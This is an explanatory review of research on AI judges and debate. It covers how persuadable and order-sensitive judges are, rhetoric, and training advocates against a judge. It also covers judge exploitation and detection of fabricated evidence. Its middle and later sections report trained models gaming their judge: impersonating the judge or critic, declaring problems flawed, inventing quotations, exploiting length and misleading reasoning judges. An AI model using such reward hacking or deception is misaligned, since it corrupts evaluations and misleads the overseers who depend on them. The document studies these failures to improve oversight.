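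In a second version of these trials, the judge also saw its own earlier decision, and the opposing argument arrived as the user's reply. The GPT models were then less likely to change their verdict, as one might expect if people and models tend to stick to what they have already said. The Claude models were much more likely to change theirs. The rate rose from 11 to 55 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 29 to 88 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to *sycophancy*, the tendency of models to agree with the user, though a judge hearing two opposing advocates has no single user to agree with.

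*Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) tests the prediction that models give in more easily to an objection in conversation than to the same objection in a side-by-side comparison. If a platform lets a customer dispute a refusal in the same chat, its AI judge receives arguments from only one party, in the setting where some models are easiest to persuade.

Adding an opponent seems to make a judge's accuracy depend less on which side an advocate argues. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), GPT-4o and the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, acting as judges, became more accurate when a single consultant argued for the right answer and much less accurate when it argued for the wrong one. Their accuracy was steadier with two debaters, although GPT-4o's results then depended more on whether the correct debater spoke first.

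### Better points or better writing

Suttle and Lillis tested whether GPT-5.1 won with new points or with better presentation by giving the advocates a summary of the arguments from the real case. If finding the right points mattered most, the summary should have helped weak advocates catch up. The average gap between advocates narrowed for 14 of the 20 judges, but never by a statistically significant amount.

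In a more direct test, an advocate with the summary argued against the same model without it. GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 were each tested this way before four judges. The version with the summary won more often in all eight match-ups, with win rates from 51 to 68 per cent. Suttle and Lillis calculate that chance would produce eight wins out of eight only 0.4 per cent of the time. Their calculation assumes the match-ups are independent, which they may not be if the judges read the same statements. GPT-4o benefited more than GPT-5.1, as one would expect if the summary supplied points the weaker advocate had missed.

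Legal content therefore seems to explain part of the advantage, but the experiment cannot show how much. The rest may not be style alone, since an advocate may win by applying a familiar point to the facts more carefully. This adds no new argument but may still help the judge.

Persuadability was lower in the Irish cases than in the American ones in 34 of 40 comparisons. Suttle and Lillis suggest that models know more American law and are therefore better at recognising a strong argument about it. But there were only five cases from each country, so the difference may come from the particular cases.

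If AI judges respond to good legal argument, lawyers should prefer the same advocates. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of statements, each pair arguing for the same side, and chose the statement more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on only 100 pairs, when random choices would produce agreement on about 90. Both graduates ranked GPT-5.1 highest, as the AI judges did. The AI judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate ranked it lowest. The AI judges may be responding to something the graduates did not value, but the graduates disagreed with each other so often that their rankings are weak evidence for this.

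Judges also differed in how they responded to the number of arguments. When one advocate made more arguments than the other, Qwen3-8B with reasoning sided with that advocate 59 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro with less reasoning. An advocate who knows which model will decide the case can therefore write to suit it. (These counts are rough. Another model produced them, and two human annotators had agreed on the number of arguments in only one of 50 statements.)

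Experiments with known right answers show more clearly how presentation can mislead a judge. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), 14 AI judges rejected wrong answers about 13 percentage points less often when the answers came with a plausible explanation. Explanations written to persuade misled the judges no more on average than plain ones. But Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna became more likely to reject a wrong answer after reading an explanation for it.

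*Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that adding persuasive phrases to incorrect mathematical solutions raised the scores older AI judges gave them, including when the judges compared two solutions. *Debate to Deceive* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that text produced through simulated debate misled automated fact-checkers.

### Rhetoric and human judges

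In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu and co-authors tested whether rhetoric can sway people even when an opponent can reply. Each of 369 participants read one AI-written debate about a detective story with a known culprit. One debater accused the culprit, the other accused an innocent suspect, and each gave three speeches. Participants saw only the debate, so they could not check the speeches against the story.

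The team left one side's arguments and rebuttals unchanged and rewrote the other's using one of four techniques: anchoring the argument to facts from the opening speech, adding length, using technical jargon, or relying on a logical fallacy such as a false choice between two options. The rewritten side accused the real culprit in only some of the cases, which let the team separate the effect of the rhetoric from the effect of being right.

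Rewriting one side's speeches moved judgements towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). When the first speaker's side had the rewritten speeches, 67 per cent of participants chose the suspect accused by the first speaker's side, compared with 50 per cent when the second speaker's side had them. The average effect is half of this difference because switching the rewritten speeches between sides takes the advantage from one side and gives it to the other.

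The estimate rests on only four stories. No single technique had a significant effect, with estimates ranging from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for added length. The longer speeches also contained an extra supporting reason, so adding length changed more than style. In ordinary debates, without rewritten speeches, 71 per cent of the 72 readers chose the first speaker's suspect, which is puzzling because it is slightly more than when the rhetoric favoured the first speaker. With so few people, this may be chance.

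The team also had six AI models judge each rewritten debate, and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the rewritten side and none moved away. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of rhetoric that had already worked on a model, and ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect. However, a real advocate could use the same method by testing several drafts on AI judges and submitting the most effective one.

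Few participants could identify the rhetoric. About 30 per cent of those who read a rewritten debate correctly named the rewritten side afterwards, and 11 per cent also named the technique. Those who correctly named the rewritten side had chosen it 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the others. Noticing the rhetoric may have protected them, but because the question came after the verdict, people may also have been readier to call a side biased once they had rejected it. Those who named the rewritten side were no more accurate about the culprit than the others, probably because the rhetoric supported the truth as often as it opposed it.

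Speaking order appeared to have a larger effect than rhetoric. Participants were right 63 per cent of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. In the debates without rewritten speeches, the figures were 75 and 32 per cent. But the side accusing the culprit always spoke first in two stories and always second in the other two, so the comparison is also between different stories. Among participants who explained their verdicts, accuracy ranged from 29 per cent in the hardest story to 72 per cent in the easiest. Differences between the stories could therefore produce much of the gap, and showing how much would require running each story in both orders.

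### How persuadable should a judge be?

Suttle and Lillis do not think there is a correct level of persuadability for a judge. In hard cases, the law may allow either answer, so counting errors cannot show how persuadable a judge should be. They conclude that it is ultimately a political question whether an effect of this size is excessive, and that the answer depends partly on how the justice system should treat people who argue less well.

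The answer also depends on why both sides get a hearing. Suttle and Lillis note that modern law treats it mainly as a matter of fairness to each party, whereas the classical principle was equally concerned with reaching the right decision. The shop's AI should be free to win the vase dispute by revealing the attempted cancellation if the aim is accuracy, but if the aim is fairness, even that win is a problem when the buyer could not afford an AI able to respond.

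Making the judge less persuadable is a poor solution, because the judge might then also ignore the cancellation. Giving both parties advocates of similar quality would reduce the unfairness while keeping the benefit of their arguments. Persuadability does most harm when the advocates are unequal, so a level of persuadability that is acceptable on a platform that supplies the same AI to both sides may be too high on one where companies bring their own.

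The strongest advocate's 90 per cent win rate before AI judges is worrying, but it does not show that human judges would be less affected. Suttle and Lillis point out that AI judges should be compared with the senior lawyers and judges who would otherwise decide such cases, but they did not test any.

### Deciding in both orders

The simplest protection against order effects is to have the judge decide twice, with the sides in swapped positions, and accept the verdict only if it stays the same. This identifies cases where order, or chance variation between runs, determined the result. In Suttle and Lillis's experiment, it would have left between 11 and 58 per cent of cases undecided, depending on the judge.

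How undecided cases are handled matters a great deal. Suppose that a judge is right 90 per cent of the time when the correct side comes first and 40 per cent when it comes second, and that the two decisions are otherwise independent.

| Procedure | Right | Wrong | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decision in random order | 65% | 35% | 0% |
| Both orders, no verdict if they differ | 36% | 6% | 58% |
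| Both orders, coin toss if they differ | 65% | 35% | 0% |

The second procedure, deciding in both orders, is right in 86 per cent of the cases it decides, but it decides fewer than half of all cases. Tossing a coin for the rest returns overall accuracy to exactly its original level. The procedure therefore helps only if the undecided cases can be handled in a better way, such as by sending them to a person.

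Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, found the same problem in experiments that balanced votes across both orders. Making one judge's output less random produced more ties. The estimated effect on accuracy differed by 9.84 percentage points depending only on whether a tie counted as no decision or was decided by a coin toss. In a legal dispute, ties might go against the party with the burden of proof, so an unstable judge would systematically favour the other party.

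Another approach is to measure a judge's preference for the text in one position and correct for it. This requires testing each judge on the task it will perform. GPT-4o-mini strongly favoured the second of two texts in *BayesJudge* (2026) when its verdict depended on order, but favoured the first answer in 21 of 29 questions in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026). *DIAL* (2026) estimates the preference by repeating comparisons in reverse order, and finds that its size and direction vary between judges. Such a correction can improve a ranking based on many comparisons, but it cannot show whether order decided a particular person's case.

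A human judge who has read the arguments in one order cannot forget them before reading them in another, so different people have to see each order. Carro and colleagues did this in their debate experiments. They also had both debaters write each turn at the same time, because earlier work had found that the second speaker could gain an advantage by answering the first within a round.

None of these methods removes the advantage of a better advocate. Deepseek-chat changed only 16 per cent of its verdicts when the order was reversed, fewer than most of the judges, but the strongest advocate won about 90 per cent of its tests against the weakest. A judge that sides with the more persuasive advocate in either position will pass the order-reversal check.

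### Looking for inconsistencies

Weak evidence suggests that judges might resist rhetoric better if they looked for contradictions in each side's account. Liu and co-authors analysed the explanations of 242 participants. Nine had based their verdict on an inconsistency, and all nine were right. Eight of the nine had read a rewritten debate, and only two of those eight chose the rewritten side, compared with 63 per cent of the other participants. But all nine had read the easiest story, where most people were right anyway. They had also noticed the inconsistency without being told to look for one, so the result does not show that such an instruction would help judges.

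The evidence that focusing on physical clues helps is mixed. Participants who relied on them were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for everyone else. In one story, about a missing necklace, the figures were 85 and 25 per cent. But in the easiest story, people who relied on physical clues did slightly worse, and the two hardest stories contained little physical evidence. Across all four stories, people who relied on physical clues still chose the rewritten side 69 per cent of the time, so this did not protect them from the rhetoric.

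Hwang and colleagues ran the closest test of instructing judges to resist persuasive language, using AI judges. Some of their prompts reduced the language's effect, but incorrect solutions still received inflated scores.

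## What do advocates learn when they are trained against a judge and each other?

The advocates in Suttle and Lillis's tests were already trained models, instructed to argue as strongly as possible. Developers can also train a model on the verdicts, so that it does more of whatever won earlier cases. Irving and colleagues proposed using debate to train models this way in 2018, but experiments that do so with capable models are recent.

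### The training loop

Advocates are usually trained with *reinforcement learning*. A model answers the same question several times, each answer receives a score called a reward, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the *policy*.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model by reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), using a simple form of debate to set the reward. Alice writes a solution to a mathematics problem, Bob writes a critique of it, and a judge reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour and Bob's is the remainder, so six votes out of eight give her 0.75 and him 0.25. One model plays both roles with different prompts, a form of *self-play*. Training updates the model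 in both roles but not the judge.

An invented example shows why a fixed judge is a problem. Suppose Alice solves 70 per cent of problems when she tries, and the judge approves 90 per cent of correct solutions and 30 per cent of wrong ones. Honest effort then gives her an average reward of 0.72. If the judge approves 95 per cent of wrong solutions written in one particular style, using that style gives her an average of 0.95. Alice only has to produce it occasionally for training to reinforce it, and because the judge is fixed, it will keep making the same mistake.

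Bob can reverse this by showing the judge the errors. If he lowers approval of all wrong solutions to 10 per cent, Alice earns 0.66 from honest effort and 0.10 from the style. But Bob also gains when the judge rejects a correct solution. If his objections lower approval of every solution to 10 per cent, Alice earns 0.10 whatever she does and has no reason to be right. Debate training therefore works only if real errors are easier to demonstrate to the judge than invented ones.

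### Training with and without an opponent

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3 models against a judge. The models answered school mathematics problems with little room to reason, and the judge saw each answer but no answer key. Training raised the judge's approval rate from 72 to 94 per cent, while accuracy stayed at 20 per cent.

Kenton and colleagues compared debate with such a baseline, in which only Alice addressed the judge. Their policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class and their judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, both Google models from 2025. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. On its own, the judge model solved about 67 per cent of the validation problems. The policy's accuracy started slightly below that and soon exceeded it. The team used the correct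 answers only to measure results, except in one comparison run that rewarded Alice directly for being right.

They tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. With TP and FP for the correct and wrong solutions that the judge approves, and TN and FN for the wrong and correct ones that it rejects, the coefficient is

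(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge approves 63 of those and 9 of the 30 wrong ones. Its accuracy is 84 per cent and the coefficient is 0.61. If Alice then learns to get 27 of the 30 wrong solutions approved, accuracy falls only to 66 per cent, but the coefficient falls to 0 because the judge now approves right and wrong solutions at the same rate.

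In the baseline, the coefficient fell steadily. Alice's accuracy rose and then declined, while her reward kept rising. With an opponent, the coefficient remained stable for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak.

| Source of the reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, no opponent | 3 | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Judge, with opponent | 4 | 74.7% | 73.7% |
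| Correct answers | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% |

Kenton and colleagues express the gain as a share of the gap between the baseline and training on correct answers. Using unrounded figures, the share is (74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63), or 45 per cent. This is uncertain because small changes in either peak move the share a lot. It would be 23 per cent if debate's true peak were at the lower end of its interval, and 66 per cent if the peak with correct answers were at the lower end of its own interval. They put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87 per cent, but admit that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

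They consider the stable accuracy more important than the two extra points. A developer who had the correct answers could stop training the baseline when its accuracy peaked, but wouldn't need a judge. Without those answers, a developer could mistake the rising reward for progress and keep training.

The debate run used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and only half of each debate batch trained Alice's solutions. Some of the judge's stability may therefore reflect slower training. The higher peak is harder to explain this way. A baseline run at the lower rate would help separate the effect of debate from that of slower training.

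When Alice trained with only the judge, she learned several kinds of deception. She wrote in an authoritative tone, skipped steps, declared problems flawed, and inserted comments written as if by the judge or Bob. She impersonated one of them in about 90 per cent of cases by 30 per cent of the way through training, and in nearly all cases by 60 per cent. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. When Bob was present, Alice did not learn to impersonate them, but she still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed.

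Two other ways of helping the judge failed. Asking it to pick the better of two solutions led to faster hacking than the baseline. A second solution lets the judge compare, but it gives nobody an incentive to point out what is wrong with the first. Making Alice write short numbered steps lowered her peak accuracy.

### Whether the two sides keep improving

If Alice and Bob improve at the same speed, their win rates stay steady even though both are still learning. To check for this, Kenton and colleagues had versions of Alice and Bob saved at one point in training play against opponents saved slightly earlier and later. Alice kept improving against the same Bob until about 40 per cent of the way through training, while Bob improved against the same Alice only for about the first 25 per cent. After those points, neither improved consistently, and the researchers saw no clear cycling, in which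 each side keeps returning to strategies it had abandoned.

These matches paired versions no more than 5 per cent of training apart, so they provide little evidence about forgetting. Forgetting would show up if a late Bob missed a trick that an early Bob had caught.

### What the critic learned

Bob was usually prompted to be an "Honest Broker" who confirms correct solutions and criticises only errors that matter. He often conceded early in training, but the reward eventually overrode this instruction. By the end he rarely conceded, and he argued in the same way as a Bob prompted to attack every solution.

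Training also overrode a prompt that told Alice to give wrong answers. Alice's accuracy returned to roughly the same peak as before, presumably because solving the problem was the easier way to win. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test because a prompt is much easier to unlearn than a habit acquired in earlier training.

Some of Bob's later critiques exposed steps that Alice had skipped or failed to justify, and these convinced the judge. Others quibbled over the problem's wording, which occasionally won a few votes but seldom a majority. This mixture depended on a word limit. In preliminary runs without one, Bob's critiques kept getting longer, and he soon won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for length. In a shorter account of the work, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that Alice's accuracy collapsed in such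 runs. They attribute Bob's advantage to moving second, since he can tailor his critique to Alice's solution while she has to prepare for any critique he might make.

The main runs limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and deducted reward for exceeding the limit. Training was stable at all three limits, though at 150 words Bob became more aggressive and sometimes dominated. A word limit is a crude way to balance the contest because it restricts useful explanations as well as padding. Kenton and colleagues believe that debate training probably leads players to hack the judge unless the rules restrict them.

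The team also weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than 50 words. Bob then relied mainly on bluffs, which easily swayed the judge. He invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem. The judge's verdicts and Alice's accuracy still held up better than they did without an opponent. Letting Alice reply to Bob improved both further and brought accuracy close to the level of ordinary debate before the stronger judge, although her replies also became more emphatic and accusatory. With the stronger judge, the extra reply made no difference.

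Bob learned to classify solutions reasonably well when the team rewarded him for doing so correctly, so his bluffing did not come from an inability to recognise correct solutions. When they rewarded him for getting the judge to reach the right verdict, he improved only slowly. The team suspects that the judge's verdicts were either too inconsistent to give him a clear signal or too hard to change, but they have not tested either explanation.

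Brown-Cohen and Kenton mostly don't mind if Bob lies, because developers keep only Alice's first response from the debate. They see Bob as a motivated attorney whose attacks make Alice's solutions more robust. A refund platform, by contrast, has to act on the verdict in each dispute, so a Bob who persuades the judge to reject valid claims does direct harm, even if future buyers write better claims.

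### A similar experiment with a worse judge

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with concurrent work by Wells and co-authors (2026), who also trained a proposer and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. In that work, the solutions also became more accurate, but the critic increasingly exploited the judge.

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and co-authors |
|---|---|---|
| Advocates | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct |
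| Weaker judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Problems | Hard contest problems | Easier problems, largely mastered at the start |
| Private reasoning | Any length | At most 768 tokens (a few hundred words) |
| Length of critique | 50 to 150 words | At most 768 tokens |
| Judge during training | Stable for much longer than without an opponent | Rejected more and more correct solutions |

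The critic in the second experiment learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. In a longer version of the debate, it agreed with the solution and then attacked it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The same pattern appeared more slowly with a stronger judge. The published curves come from a single random seed, so they show that this can happen but not how often.

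The difficulty of the problems probably explains part of the difference. If 95 per cent of solutions are right, a critic who objects only to real errors can win at most 5 per cent of debates, and can win more only by getting the judge to reject correct work. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, about a third of solutions were wrong at the start and a quarter at the peak, so honest criticism could earn more reward. A tight limit on reasoning also makes real errors harder to find without making false accusations harder to write. If this explanation is right, critics will become less honest as solvers improve, but neither experiment tested this.

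The two experiments also differed in their models, judge and word limits, so comparing them cannot show which factor mattered most. However, the early runs by Kenton and colleagues used the same kind of models without a word limit and failed, so harder problems and better models were not enough on their own.

Solutions could improve while the judge got worse because training compares several solutions to the same problem, so the reward only has to favour the correct ones. If the critic brings approval down to 30 per cent for correct solutions and 10 per cent for wrong ones, Alice is still three times as likely to win with a correct solution. But if the same judge were used to decide whether to accept a solution, it would reject 70 per cent of the correct ones.

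### Earlier training and a cheaper substitute

The first training experiments gave debaters sides to defend and hid the source text from the judge. Anthropic (2023) published an early progress update on such training, but later researchers noted that the training had not significantly improved judges' accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first clear gain. Its debaters argued about short stories of 5,000 to 8,000 words and could show the judge certified quotations (*Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about the work). Judges became more accurate as the debaters became better at winning, but not when the researchers trained a lone consultant to persuade. Because half the debaters had to defend the wrong answer, the experiment could not show whether the prospect of a debate makes a model choose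 better answers.

In 2026, Gould and co-authors at Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested this more cheaply, without training the models. For each question, they generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some tests, 20 replies to each critique. A weaker judge scored every combination. They then imitated training by *best-of-N* selection, which draws *N* items from the pool and keeps the one with the highest score. With *N* = 10, this picks the highest-scoring of the 50 solutions 18 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for a random choice. For critiques, the selection keeps the one that most lowers the judge's score for the solution.

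The tasks were programming problems, visual logic puzzles and formal mathematical proofs. On the programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made them more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critic removed this effect, but selecting the most effective critiques gave no measurable improvement over selecting critiques at random. Replies from the proposer helped on the programming problems and the puzzles but reduced accuracy on the proofs.

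This seems to conflict with preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, in which training with a fixed critic did no better than training with none. They concluded that Bob must learn alongside Alice. But the methods apply very different amounts of pressure. Best-of-10 picks from answers the model would already give, while thousands of updates can teach the model to use a trick on every question that it almost never used before. A trained critic may be worth having only after Alice has learned what a fixed critic misses. Arcadia Alignment suggests something similar, but warns that its method used only 28 main questions and could have missed small effects.

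### Would a stronger judge solve the problem?

Kenton and colleagues argue that hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) asked whether that gap matters more than the judge's quality. Wang trained two small Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics, using 12 pairings of model and judge and no opponent. The table shows six pairings with the smaller model, which solved 33 per cent of test problems before training. Judge quality is the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one.

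| Judge | Quality before training | Wrong answers approved, before → late in training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.740 | 45% → 99% | 9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.762 | 45% → 91% | 11% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.829 | 27% → 89% | 21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.842 | 28% → 76% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 27% → 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 16% → 47% | 33% |

After training, better judges tended to approve fewer wrong answers, with a rank correlation of −0.69 across all 12 pairings. But even the best of these judges approved nearly three times as many wrong answers as it had before training, and the policy trained against it became no more accurate.

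Two comparisons chosen in advance count against the gap between judge and policy as the main cause. In one, the judge with the larger lead over its policy should have resisted being fooled for at least as long as the other judge, but its policy fooled it 3.5 times sooner. Wang nevertheless concludes that 12 pairings are too few to separate the two explanations formally. Nearly all the judges were also at least as large as the policy, so the results provide little evidence about judges far weaker than the advocates.

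Models may learn to deceive even a judge that reasons before deciding. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies against small judges and checked the results with a larger model, gpt-oss-120b. Policies trained against judges that gave an immediate score soon learned to exploit them, and the larger model rated these policies lower and lower. Policies trained against reasoning judges won high ratings from the larger model too, but did so with outputs that misled judges about whether they had carried out the task properly. These outputs also deceived GPT-4.1 in a public test of creative writing. Before training, the two types of judge had differed little on a fixed set of examples, so a good score on such a test does not show how a judge will perform once a model is trained against it.

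Panels of judges have a similar limitation. The wrong answers in Zhou's experiment also fooled judges from other model families, and a panel that required three families to agree still approved 55 per cent of them. Training against the panel's verdict did not solve the problem.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, use *exposure* to predict which of a judge's weaknesses a policy will find. Exposure is the rate at which the policy produces a pattern multiplied by the rate at which the judge wrongly accepts it. In a batch of 256 answers, a pattern that appears in 2 per cent of answers and that the judge wrongly accepts 60 per cent of the time receives about three rewards. A pattern that appears in only 0.5 per cent of answers and that the judge wrongly accepts 90 per cent of the time receives about one, so training finds the first pattern sooner even though the judge is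 more likely to accept the second.

The patterns were degenerate answers with no real solution in them, and the judges had the correct answer for comparison. Of 36 main training runs, 12 led to exploitation. The first pattern to take over had the highest exposure in all 12 but the highest acceptance rate in only 6. When the team blocked one pattern by rule in four further runs, another took over each time. In some runs, a second pattern later replaced the first because the judge accepted it more often. Fixing the flaw currently being exploited may therefore only determine which one is exploited next.

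The solver exploited the judge only on hard problems. The training method compares rewards within a group of eight answers to the same problem. If the judge approves only one answer, that answer gets an update about 4.6 times as strong as it would if the judge approved six. On hard problems, a trick is often the only answer that wins approval, so it gets the stronger update. In debate, hard problems give an honest critic plenty of real errors to find, but they also give a solver the most to gain from deception.

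Brown-Cohen and Kenton hypothesise that strong enough optimisation will exploit flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the process prevents it. In the study by Lyu and colleagues, however, one judge built to check answers was not exploited in any run. The team also had to plant the exploitative patterns in the policies beforehand, because the original model almost never produced them and control runs showed no exploitation within 300 updates. A sound judge, or a policy that starts without these patterns, can evidently prevent exploitation for a while, at least when the judge has an answer key.

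### Training the judge as well

An obvious response is to keep updating the judge because, as the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains, a changing policy produces answers unlike those on which the judge was reliable. Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, measured this with image generators that score their own pictures. A fixed scorer's rankings correlated at 0.76 with those of an outside panel of models at first, but at only 0.18 after the generator had changed a great deal.

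Chen and Pan updated the scorer on its own verdicts five times. Each time, its agreement with the panel recovered briefly and then fell again, and the peaks sank from 0.50 to 0.19. When the scorer shared trainable parameters with the generator, training also damaged the scorer directly, making it worse at ranking a fixed set of good and bad images. Locking the scorer after a short warm-up and having the outside panel score about one picture in 16 worked. Kenton and colleagues avoid this direct damage because their judge is a separate model, but Alice and Bob share parameters and may interfere with each other's learning.

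Other experiments show that updating the judge can help. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) trained one model to find answers that a scoring model wrongly rewarded, then added them to the scorer's training data, which made the scorer harder to hack. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reached a similar conclusion, but it measured the improvement with another AI judge, which could share some of the scorer's errors. *J-Zero* (2026) trained a judge alongside one model that set tasks and another that solved them, and the judge's score on an independent test rose slightly, from 92.61 to 93.95 per cent. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), Beigi, Jin and colleagues left the scorer unchanged and trained a separate auditor to recognise exploitation from the scorer's internal activity.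 The auditor also helped in areas where it had not trained, but exploitation carried over to new areas too, as a model that learned to cheat on code became more sycophantic.

Improvements on known cases may not carry over to new ones. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), developers adjusted a judge's instructions until it agreed with human labels 80 per cent of the time on 15 software projects. On the full set of 54, it agreed 51.9 per cent of the time.

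Repeated updates could also make the advocates and judge cycle through the same strategies. Suppose a judge rewards confident arguments, so advocates learn to sound certain. Developers retrain the judge to discount certainty, and the advocates learn to sound modest. If the next round of training contains only modest arguments, the judge may stop discounting confident ones, and sounding certain will work again. None of the experiments above has shown this happening in debates, but cycles are a known problem when AI systems learn games by self-play.

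The usual remedy, described in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), is to train against a mixture of all past opponents instead of only the latest. This wastes training on opponents that are now easy to beat, so a refined version samples each opponent in proportion to (1 − *x*)^*p*, where *x* is the chance of beating it. With *p* = 2, an opponent beaten half the time appears 25 times as often as one beaten 90 per cent of the time. The equivalent for a judge would be to keep old tricks in its training data and give most weight to those that still fool it.

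Training against a mixture of old opponents prevents forgetting but cannot reveal a flaw that nobody has noticed. According to the survey, policy and judge may settle on a new, better hidden form of hacking, and the reward and the judge's test results could both still look good. Checking for this requires some cases with independently established answers, as with Chen and Pan's outside panel. Such cases are easy to find in mathematics. A refund platform that retrained its judge on the platform's past decisions would be more like the scorer that learned from its own verdicts.

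## Can fabricated evidence still be detected as generators and detectors adapt?

Training can set a forger against a detector, much as it sets Alice against Bob. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) used this kind of contest to build image generators. One network, the generator, turns random numbers into pictures. Another, the discriminator, receives a mixture of real and generated pictures and estimates the probability that each one is real. The paper compares the two networks to counterfeiters and police, who force each other to improve.

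### A forger trained against its detector

The two networks play a *minimax* game, in which one side tries to lower a score and the other tries to raise it:

min over *G*, max over *D*: *V*(*D*, *G*) = 𝔼[log *D*(*x*)] + 𝔼[log(1 − *D*(*G*(*z*)))].

Here 𝔼 means an average, *x* is a real picture, *z* is the random input and *G*(*z*) is the picture the generator makes from it. *D* is the probability the discriminator assigns to a picture being real. Training alternates between the discriminator, which raises the score by giving real pictures high probabilities and generated ones low, and the generator, which lowers the score by making pictures that the discriminator gives high probabilities.

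Let *p* be how often a given picture occurs among real ones and *q* how often it occurs among generated ones. For that picture, the discriminator wants the value *y* that maximises *p* log *y* + *q* log(1 − *y*), which is *y* = *p*/(*p* + *q*). If a certain pattern of cracks appears in 3 of every 1,000 real photographs of broken vases and 9 of every 1,000 generated ones, the best estimate from the pattern alone is 3/12, or a 25 per cent chance that the photograph is real. (The formula assumes that the two kinds are equally common to begin with.)

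The generator does best when it reproduces the real distribution exactly. Then *p* equals *q* for every picture, the best discriminator always outputs one half, and detection falls to chance. Goodfellow and colleagues prove that training reaches this point if both networks have unlimited capacity and the discriminator reaches its best response at each step. Real networks can represent only a limited range of distributions, so the proof doesn't show that any actual generator has reached this point.

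Disputes also differ from this game in that the detector is often older than the generator, whereas the discriminator trains on the generator it faces. An older detector misses fakes it could have learned to catch. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) applies this point to the screening of manuscripts. A forger can also choose among many generators, and the developers of most of them presumably aim for pictures that users like, not pictures that beat a particular detector. This may make detection easier, because a generator that never trained against a detector may leave traces that such training would have removed.

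### What one photograph can reveal

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) sets a limit on how well any detector can perform. It measures performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine item. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5. The limit depends on the *total variation distance*, or TV, which is the largest difference, across all properties, between the share of fake items and the share of genuine items that have a given property. If 70 per cent of generated photographs and 20 per cent of real ones have an odd repeated texture, and no other property or combination of properties shows a larger gap, TV is 0.5.

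A detector's AUROC is at most 1/2 + TV − TV²/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of genuine and fake items. The share of fakes it catches can exceed the share of genuine items it wrongly flags by at most TV.

| TV | Best possible AUROC | Most fakes caught if 1% of genuine items are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 51% |
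| 0.89 | 0.99 | 90% |

The bound was stated for text, but it holds for any two distributions. It does not determine how large TV is. Sadasivan and colleagues argue that better generators will make TV smaller, and they found that it fell as model size increased, both in a toy language and in the GPT-2 family. To make the GPT-2 estimate feasible, they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared sequences of groups. These results support the direction of the trend for old models, but they give no figure for current models or for pictures of broken pottery.

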